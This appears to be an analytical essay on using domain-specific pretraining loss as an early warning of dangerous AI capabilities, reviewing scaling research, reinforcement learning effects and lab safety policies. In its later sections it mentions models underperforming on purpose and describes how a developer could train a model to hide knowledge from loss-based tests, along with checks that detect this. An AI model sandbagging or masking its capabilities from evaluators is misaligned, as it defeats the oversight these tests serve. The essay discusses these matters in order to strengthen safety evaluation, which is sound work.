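The slowdown therefore matters a great deal, and Epoch AI's estimates of it come from an internal poll. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it by showing volunteers a text word by word and recording when they become 90% confident of its source.

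The method rests on these premises:

1. Producing text of the right kind amounts to doing the task.
2. A model whose text experts cannot distinguish from a human's is as competent as the human.
3. The irreducible loss in the scaling law is the true unpredictability of the text.
4. Human judges are slower than the ideal judge by a constant factor.
5. The scaling law holds for many more orders of magnitude of compute.

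The third premise makes the method hard to apply to a single field. The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text rather than scientific data, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Virology papers have their own irreducible loss, and at the median slowdown the target is only 0.017 nats above it. An error of 0.02 nats in estimating the irreducible loss would be larger than the gap the evaluator is trying to measure.

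Even if all five premises hold, the result is an upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a model can play Go very well in a style easily distinguished from a human's. Similarly, a model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure while writing prose that any virologist would recognise as a machine's. An alarm set at the level of indistinguishability could therefore go off much too late. The Direct Approach supports the claim that sufficiently low loss implies ability, but setting a warning threshold requires knowing the highest loss at which a model can already have the ability.

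### What a finished paper leaves out

Epoch AI uses papers to represent all scientific work. *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' explanation of the method, quotes Epoch AI calling the production of papers "the hardest bottleneck". The reasoning is that a convincing paper comes from forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results, so a model that reliably produces such papers must be able to do something equivalent.

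*Process vs. Product* objects that models train on the final products of exploratory work and not on the process. For example, they train on books but not on the writing and editing that produced them. A virology paper describes the procedure that worked, usually without the failed cultures that preceded it, and a published exploit rarely includes the attempts that only crashed the program. A model could predict both kinds of text well and still be bad at troubleshooting, which is much of what SecureBio's virology test measures.

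A judge who sees only text also can't check whether an experiment took place. A model could write results sections with invented measurements that look just like real ones. It could reach very low loss on papers by learning what results usually look like, without having discovered anything. It would also have no practice in handling samples or equipment.

This objection is weaker for software. Anyone can run an exploit or a training script to see whether it works, and a developer can measure loss on records of failed experiments as well as on finished code. Models may also learn to recover from failure during later training, in which case loss on finished papers would understate their ability.

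### Ten tokens in a thousand

Success at a task can depend on a few tokens, such as one number in a procedure or one condition in a program. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisive ones, and a model succeeds only if it gets all ten right. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of getting each one right, given that the earlier ones were right.

| Probability of each decisive token | Average loss on those ten tokens | Their contribution to loss on the whole text | Chance of getting all ten right |
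|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.0230 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0069 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.0022 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 60% |

Suppose a model succeeds at a task only if it gets ten particular tokens right in a 1,000-token text. Raising the probability of each of those ten tokens from 0.1 to 0.5 makes success about 10 million times as likely but lowers the average loss by only 0.016 nats. On a text with a loss of 2, that is less than 1%, which is too small to count as a real difference between models with different tokenizers. Multiplying the probability of each of the other 990 tokens by 1.016 instead would lower the loss by the same amount but leave the chance of success at 1 in 10 billion.

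The table also suggests how loss could give an early warning. By the time the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, its loss on the decisive tokens has fallen from 2.30 to 0.69. An evaluator could see this large improvement while nearly every attempt still failed by measuring loss on only those tokens, but not by measuring loss on the whole text.

Finding the decisive tokens is harder than the example suggests. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from those words. In four open models, the differing words had more influence than others but explained at most about half of the difference on two grammar tests. Full stops accounted for a small part of the rest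 in most of the models. The share explained by the differing words was unrelated to accuracy. If this happens even in sentences built around a single contrast, an evaluator who marks the important terms in a virology paper will probably miss part of what the model has learned.

Multiplying the probabilities in one reference text usually understates the chance of success, because most tasks accept many different wordings and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

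### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a formal theory of the same problem. They consider a model that makes *N* attempts at a task, with a checker that picks the best one. What matters is whether the model gives good responses enough probability to produce one within *N* attempts. They define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

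Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response drawn from the distribution of the training data, *π* is that distribution's probability for the response, and *π̂* is the model's probability for it. The coverage profile is the share of responses to which the model assigns a probability at least *N* times too low, and lower values are better.

The KL divergence of whole responses is the average logarithm of the same ratio. Loss thus depends on the average of this logarithm, and coverage depends on how often the logarithm is very large. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one correct answer. One model gives every correct answer a probability of 1.8%, which is a loss of 4 nats per answer. Another gives 80 of the correct answers a probability of 1 and the other 20 a probability of about 1 in 500 million, which is a loss of 20 nats for each of those 20. Both models have an average loss of 4 nats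 per answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the even model solves | Problems the uneven model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 17 | 80 |
| 100 | 84 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

Which model is better depends on the number of attempts, and the average loss does not show this. This dependence probably matters more for exploits than for laboratory work, because an attacker can often test thousands of candidate exploits automatically, whereas each laboratory experiment requires time and materials.

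Low loss does guarantee good coverage, but the guarantee is weak. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\text{seq}}}{\ln N - 1},$$

where *D*_seq is the KL divergence summed over the whole response. If a model's reducible loss is 0.05 nats per token, *D*_seq is 50 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing that the model misses no more than 10% of responses would then take a number of attempts with more than 200 digits.

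Their main result is that training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than this bound suggests. One reason is that rare cases can dominate the loss. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 times, and none of a model's 500 training examples includes it. If the model copies the observed frequencies, it gives the event a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite even though it fails in only 0.1% of cases.

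Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when models had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when they had many.

Calculating coverage requires the true probability of each response, which nobody knows for real text, so evaluators cannot directly replace loss with coverage. Chen and colleagues suggest proxies based on comparing several models. Their theory also assumes that successful responses are reasonably common in the training data. If nobody has published a working solution to a hazardous task, or the developer has filtered the solutions out, the theory does not predict whether a model will find one.

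### Abilities that appear below a threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or number of training tokens.

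Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the test sets. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in each language, models scored no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy, so the threshold was not just an effect of marking each answer right or wrong.

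Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that loss on written-out correct answers fell smoothly, with no sign of a threshold. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model raises its probability for the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01, and does the same for three wrong answers. Its loss on the correct answer falls by 2.3 nats, but it still gives all four answers the same probability. A smooth fall in answer loss can therefore mean that a model is learning the topic and style of the answers but can't yet pick the correct one. The fall might be a useful warning, but some models could get this far and never learn to pick the correct answer.

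The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and tokenizer. They stress that extrapolating from the scores of models with loss above the threshold would not have predicted scores below it. It is more promising that four test sets shared one threshold. If a hazardous task shared a threshold with a harmless task of similar difficulty, an evaluator could find that threshold using the harmless task. Du and colleagues did not test this, and their four sets cover only two kinds of test, each in two languages.

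Later work by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) forecast scores without using loss. They fitted the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget, keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. This extrapolated better than predicting loss from the budget and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. A developer scaling up a fixed recipe may therefore not need loss to forecast familiar benchmarks. But an evaluator who can measure a finished model's loss doesn't have to predict it, which avoids the error of the first step. The direct method also requires the training budget, which outsiders often don't know, and it needs smaller models' accuracy scores to contain some signal, which they often don't on hazardous tasks.

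### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still differ in ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text. Because they knew exactly how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. They then found three ways to change performance on other tasks without changing loss:

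- They kept training after the loss had stopped falling, and accuracy continued to rise.
- They used larger models, which did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
- They added a training objective designed to harm performance on other tasks, and the resulting models did worse at the same loss.

The differences remained when Liu and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on the models' internal representations. The classifier even worked better with these representations than with the exact correct probabilities, which by definition have the lowest possible loss. Loss did not reflect this useful information inside the models, as with Evo 2 and virulence. The better models were also flatter, meaning small changes to their parameters raised the loss less.

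Liu and colleagues used models of up to 730 million parameters that filled in masked words, and they say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text was not computationally feasible. Their results therefore mainly prove that loss does not determine ability. The 2026 experiments with the Nexus training method and with weight decay are better evidence that training methods can have similar effects in ordinary language models.

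Chen and colleagues cite five studies, including a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, as evidence that starting from a better next-token predictor does not ensure better results later. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, reviews similar findings. In one, further pretraining made models worse after fine-tuning. In another, choosing the version of a robot's control model with the lowest loss gave much worse results than choosing a version based on trial runs.

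The link between lower loss and success at a task is particularly weak among models that are nearly alike. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, further trained copies of Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news and online comments, replacing some words with related ones. They compared each model with a copy trained on the same amount of unaltered text. The correlation between improvement in perplexity and improvement in accuracy on seven classification tasks was 0.38 across 32 models trained with one way of choosing the replacement words, and 0.30 across 32 trained with another. Perplexity gains accounted for 14% and 9% of the variation in accuracy gains, and many models improved on one measure but got worse on the other. These results are compatible with the strong correlations across public models, because those models differ far more in both loss and ability.

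### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Both steps can greatly change how well a model performs a task without changing the base model's loss. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), for example, reports that the open model SmolLM3 scored 58.4% on mathematical reasoning before this later training and 82.8% after. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the later training included examples from the benchmark's training set. The paper interprets its results to mean that pretraining makes good performance possible, and later training greatly reduces how much extra information a user has to supply to get it. On this view, a base model's loss would be a better guide to what someone could get the model to do than to what the model does at first.

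Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

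Pretraining loss on held-out games closely predicted puzzle scores after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 with a small amount of reinforcement learning compute and −0.99 with 10,000 times as much. Loss predicted scores less closely before reinforcement learning. This suggests that base models, and models with little reinforcement learning, can have similar loss but different scores partly because some use what they know better than others, and that more reinforcement learning reduces this variation.

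Shen and colleagues summarise their results in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

*R* is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, *L* is its pretraining loss, and *C*_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. *f*(*L*) is the value of *R* when *C*_RL equals a reference level, *C*_ref, and *g* is the increase in *R* for each tenfold increase in *C*_RL. *g* depends on model size *N* and even more on the number of pretraining tokens *T*. In an invented example where *f*(*L*) is 40% and *g* is 6 percentage points, the model solves 28% of puzzles with a hundredth of the reference compute.

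A loss threshold means little unless the evaluator states how much reinforcement learning the model has had. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of the training budget to use for reinforcement learning grows with the total. For a model of 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% over the range of budgets they studied. If developers follow this pattern, newer models will succeed at the same tasks at a higher pretraining loss than older ones did, and evaluators who rely on a threshold based on the older models will be warned too late.

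The pattern also appeared in mathematics. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But all 14 came from one training run, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so token count would probably have predicted the scores about as well.

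Both experiments are encouraging for domain loss, since the models trained mostly or entirely on text from the relevant field. But neither experiment compares domain loss with general loss, so they don't show that domain loss adds predictive value beyond general loss. The chess models also trained on the same kind of data with the same method, and loss predicts task success best under those conditions.

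Reinforcement learning helped much less when models had 16 attempts at each puzzle. The larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often helped more than reinforcement learning did. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

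*Beyond Validation Loss* reports a 2026 finding that a model's success over many attempts can predict its performance after reinforcement learning better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary score does. This fits the coverage principle, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. An evaluator could therefore measure loss on a field's text and give the model many attempts at easier tasks in the same field.

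A theoretical result shows how reinforcement learning could turn a tiny difference in loss into a large difference in ability. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a simple model trained on data in which a share *p* of the answers, less than a third, include the steps used to reach them. The model has difficulty learning from pretraining alone, but reinforcement learning brings it to perfect accuracy in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

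To see why so few rounds can be enough, suppose that answers with working are always right, direct answers are right half the time, and each round trains the model only on its correct answers. The odds that the model shows its working then double every round, so a rate of 1% rises to more than half after seven rounds. If answers with working made up 1% of the training text, they would have little effect on average loss but would make this later improvement possible. If rare hazardous text can do the same, average domain loss might be a poor early indicator of what a model can do after reinforcement learning.

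### Longer reasoning, retries and tools

Writing out reasoning also changes what a model can do with the same pretraining. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned each chess model both with and without written-out continuations. Among the larger models, those that wrote out continuations solved more puzzles within 16 attempts, especially the hard ones. But after reinforcement learning, models considered more alternatives at each point without looking further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves. A model with low loss and long reasoning may still fail at tasks with many steps that depend on one another.

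Tools can have a much larger effect if they tell a model which step went wrong. Return to the task with ten decisive tokens, and treat each as a separate step. Suppose a tool confirms each step before the model moves on, and the model can retry a failed step. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing the task is

$$\bigl[1-(1-p)^m\bigr]^{10},$$

where *p* is the chance of getting a step right and *m* is the number of attempts allowed per step.

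| Chance of getting a step right | One attempt per step | Five attempts per step | Twenty attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 7,500 | 27% |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 1,000 | 73% | More than 99.9% |

Each model's loss is the same in every column. With 20 attempts per step, even the weaker model completes the task more than a quarter of the time. These success rates are too high, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent, and because many errors show up only several steps later. But they show how a tool could make a model dangerous at a loss that seemed safe without it.

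Tools probably shift the relation between domain loss and success more in some hazardous fields than in others. A debugger shows within seconds where an exploit failed, and a training script reports its results automatically, but a failed cell culture may go unnoticed for days and give little indication of the cause. As tools improve, a loss threshold for cybersecurity or AI research would therefore need revising more often than one for virology. The models in the experiments described here had no tools, so the size of this shift remains unmeasured.

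## Domain loss as an early warning in safety testing

Full tests for dangerous abilities take time and specialist staff, so developers need a quicker, simpler way to decide which models require them. In 2025 Anthropic planned to base this decision partly on how well a model handled coding and scientific data during pretraining. It has since dropped that rule and relies on the judgement of its staff. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using loss to compare developers and help set shared limits. Neither company appears to have shown that any level of loss on hazardous text gives warning that a model can succeed at a hazardous task.

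### How developers decide when to test

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute (the compute an ordinary model would need for the same performance) was four times that of the last one. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also counted, because Anthropic had no metric for those gains. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a "weighted aggregation of datasets relevant to our Capability Thresholds", such as coding and science, though it called this an open research question.

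Under the policy, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, Anthropic would also monitor the effective compute of later models during pretraining and pause training any that reached the first model's level.

A fourfold increase in effective compute lowers loss only slightly. Suppose the reducible part of a model's loss is 0.200 nats per token and falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15 (both values are invented). Four times the compute reduces it to about 0.162. An error of 0.01 in the new loss could make the increase look as small as 2.7-fold or as large as sixfold. A developer can keep its errors well below that by testing its own models on the same text with the same tokenizer, but comparisons between developers are much less precise.

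Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no trigger based on loss or effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and analyses a new public model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A footnote on automated AI research still uses an idea similar to effective compute. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it about 81-fold.

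Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger, but the company dropped the buffer in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on the policy's web page that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. An early warning based on loss would need the same kind of prediction.

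OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen in advance, and can follow them with deeper studies such as laboratory trials. Domain loss could serve as one of these automated tests, since they are meant to measure proxies, but the framework's testing rules don't mention it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had suspected earlier that the model had reached that level and ran additional evaluations before deciding.

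The evaluation organisation METR keeps the fourfold rule in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, its template for developers behind the frontier. These developers would start with benchmarks that take few resources to run. Once a model passed a set score, they would run full assessments and repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simpler filter, in which models below a certain amount of training compute skip the assessments. Both documents make an exception for models trained on biological sequences, which is sensible because total compute, like general loss, does not show what a model has learned about one field.

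Regulators also use raw compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this one depends on legal compute thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to recommending domain loss today. It lists domain perplexity among its leading indicators and reports that some developers have begun building dashboards to track such indicators during training. A large departure from the pattern of earlier models may justify immediate investigation. An unexpectedly poor result may also justify it, because the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose. But the Forum says nobody can yet reliably predict how a given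 improvement will translate into real-world abilities.

### OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The essay includes measurements that OpenAI had kept private. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

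In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers loss a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a commenter who thinks loss is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects those gains, unlike a count of operations.

The figure of 0.76 is weaker evidence for an early warning than it may seem, because OpenAI identified it after the models had succeeded, in a series of models that were improving in almost every way. It also links loss on code to success in mathematics. The proposal treats codebase loss as a measure of general ability, as OpenAI's staff did in 2025.

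Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, he objected that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. He also argued that limiting only pretraining would push developers to scale up reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

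Developers could make their losses largely comparable if an independent body gave them all the same private text and they reported bits per byte. Different tokenizers might still cause errors of 1 or 2%. At a loss of 0.9, a 2% error is 0.018, about a thirteenth of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. That is small enough to tell generations of models apart, but too large to separate models with similar losses.

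The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious, because a base model's loss doesn't change during later training. The training run that OpenAI paused in August was for reinforcement learning, as eWeek reported, so pretraining loss could not have tracked its progress. If loss is used only to schedule tests, a separate rule can cover later training, as Anthropic's six-month rule did. But a limit on development based on loss would give developers a reason to make their progress through later training instead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests and has not decided the exact threshold.

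### Choosing the text and its control

An evaluator building such an indicator for one hazard would first ask experts which missing skills currently stop people from causing harm. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from idea to release, and its tests include troubleshooting laboratory work. Evaluators could collect separate text for each stage that depends on written knowledge. Loss would be of little use for stages that depend more on actions than on knowledge, such as obtaining materials.

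Each collection needs a harmless control from the same field, with the same format and from the same period. These pairs are possible examples:

| Hazard | Text close to the threat | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Troubleshooting records from laboratories that study human viruses | Similar records from laboratories that study plant viruses |
| Cyberattacks | Unpublished exploits and vulnerability reports for software that has since been repaired | Unpublished reports and fixes for ordinary faults in the same software |
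| Automated AI research | Private logs of training experiments, including failed ones | Private logs of other large computing projects |

The evaluator then measures general loss and domain loss on earlier models or checkpoints and works out how the two losses are normally related. Suppose domain loss has usually been 0.30 + 0.80 × general loss, with a typical error of 0.01. A new checkpoint has a general loss of 1.90, so its expected domain loss is 1.82. If the measured domain loss is 1.77, it is below the expected value by five times the typical error, which general loss alone would not show.

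The control helps explain the difference. If loss on the plant-virus records is as expected, the model has probably learned something specific to human viruses. If that loss has also fallen 0.05 more than expected, the model may have become better at laboratory virology in general, which could be just as dangerous, so the control should not cancel an alarm. An evaluator who watched only the difference between the two losses would miss any shared improvement, so the level of domain loss needs its own threshold.

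### False alarms and misses

Suppose an evaluator measures the domain loss of 1,000 models, of which 100 would succeed at a hazardous task after the usual later training. Losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 1.70 for the dangerous models and 1.80 for the others. The evaluator fully tests every model whose loss is below a chosen threshold. The numbers are invented.

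| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 1.75 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 227 |
| 1.80 | 98 | 2 | 450 | 548 |

With a threshold of 1.80, more than four alarms in five are false. But raising the threshold from 1.75 to 1.80 catches 14 more dangerous models, with 321 extra tests. The 1.80 threshold is therefore the best of the three if missing a dangerous model is worse than running about 23 unnecessary tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessing whether a model has the skills that attackers lack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. For a hazard that could kill many people, an evaluator should accept a lot of false alarms.

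The example also shows how many full tests an evaluator could avoid if domain loss predicts danger better than general loss does. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by only 1.5 standard deviations on general loss, compared with 2 on domain loss. An evaluator who used general loss to catch the same 98 dangerous models would have 622 false alarms instead of 450. Domain loss would therefore avoid 172 full tests per 1,000 models, though it would avoid none if it separated the groups no better than general loss.

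Better reinforcement learning or tools could make the threshold obsolete by allowing models to succeed at a higher loss. If the dangerous group's average loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80, the threshold of 1.80 would catch 50 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 98.

The warning also has to come early enough to leave time for the tests. In an 80-day training run at a steady pace, developers have 60 days left if the model crosses the threshold after a quarter of its training, but only eight if it crosses after nine tenths. Late crossings may be common, because loss tends to fall quickly when developers lower the learning rate near the end. Developers can reduce this problem by forecasting the final loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and comparing the forecast with the threshold before training starts.

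### Secrecy, access and gaming

A collection of text chosen for its relevance to weapons is dangerous to hold because, even if every document in it is public, it would save an attacker a lot of searching. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using material that is close to the threat but leaves out the most dangerous steps, though the loss may then be less informative. The collection can also be small, since Huang and colleagues needed only about 3 million characters of web text to compare their models. Companies cannot get some of the most relevant text. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government would have to hold that text and run the measurement.

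Outside evaluators often can't compute loss because developers don't give them token probabilities. A developer could compute the loss for them and return only one total per document, but it would then have the text and could train on it. Evaluators could avoid this by working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the same arrangement would work for measuring loss on a private text collection. Some developers may still refuse to publish the results. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

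Developers could also train a model to have a higher loss on the test text, for example by teaching it to give low probabilities to virology terms. Evaluators can check for this by briefly fine-tuning the model on similar text. If its loss quickly drops to that of an ordinary model, the knowledge was probably still there. Evaluators can also correct for word frequencies, as Shilov and colleagues did, and replace the test text without notice. Developers have much less reason to cheat if an alarm leads to two weeks of testing than if it stops a training run.

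A model that can search the internet may need little stored knowledge. It could predict virology papers badly from memory and still find a procedure, understand it and help someone follow it. Evaluators could also measure the model's loss on the test text after giving it relevant reference documents to read. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.80 bits per byte without the references, and reading them lowers the first model's loss to 0.77 and the second's to 0.65. The second model makes much better use of what it reads, which the measurement without references would not show. The references must not contain the test text or close copies of it. This open-book measurement would still not show whether a model can find the right documents by itself or carry out a long plan.

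### Designing the missing test

A direct test of whether domain loss improves predictions of success at hazardous tasks could work as follows:

1. Researchers take one strong base model and continue pretraining many copies of it. They vary the share of text from the hazardous field and, separately, the amount of general training. Starting from a strong model avoids the problem of small models that fail every task.
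2. They measure general, domain and control loss on every copy before any later training.
3. They register their predictions, including the formula, the threshold and the rules for excluding a model.
4. They give all the copies the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tools, then test them on hazardous tasks with partial credit. The people who run these tests do not know the losses.
5. They fit one predictor that uses general loss and another that also uses domain loss, then compare their errors on copies trained on mixtures that neither predictor has seen.

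Registering the predictions stops researchers from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, which can make a fixed plan undesirable. Researchers could find many of those flaws in a trial run on a harmless field, such as medicine, before registering the plan for the hazardous field.

The number of models needed depends on how much domain loss adds. For an 80% chance of detecting the addition at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

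$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{1-R^2_{GD}}{R^2_{GD}-R^2_{G}} + 3,$$

where *R²_G* is the share of the variation in success that general loss explains, and *R²_GD* is the share that both losses explain together.

| Explained by general loss | Explained by both losses | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 90% | 23 |
| 88% | 90% | 42 |
| 60% | 64% | 74 |
| 60% | 62% | 152 |

The last two rows are more realistic if the hazardous tests are noisy. A success rate of 50% on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 tasks.

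Varying the data mixtures can greatly reduce the number of models a test needs. If general and domain loss have a correlation of 0.97, only about 6% of the variation in domain loss is independent of general loss. With a correlation of 0.5, the independent share is 75%, nearly 13 times as much. A test that would have needed 152 models then needs about 15, if the range of domain losses, the effect of domain loss on success and the noise all stay the same. But the models that developers build may differ much less in their data. Researchers would have to report how much success changes for a given change in domain loss, so that evaluators can work out how much the effect matters for ordinary models.

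Testing for early warning takes more models. Researchers would use some of them to set a threshold, then measure how much more training the others need to get from the alarm to the first success. To show with 95% confidence that the alarm misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, they would need to test about 60 dangerous models with no misses. Sixty copies of the same base model would be weaker evidence than 60 independent models, because an unusual feature of the original could affect every copy.

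Training copies on extra hazardous text would also create the kind of model that the alarm is supposed to detect. Researchers could avoid this by only removing hazardous text, but they would then have to pretrain each model from scratch, because a copy of a finished model has already learned from that text. Training copies on extra text takes less compute, but it should be done only in a laboratory that can keep the models secure and delete them afterwards.
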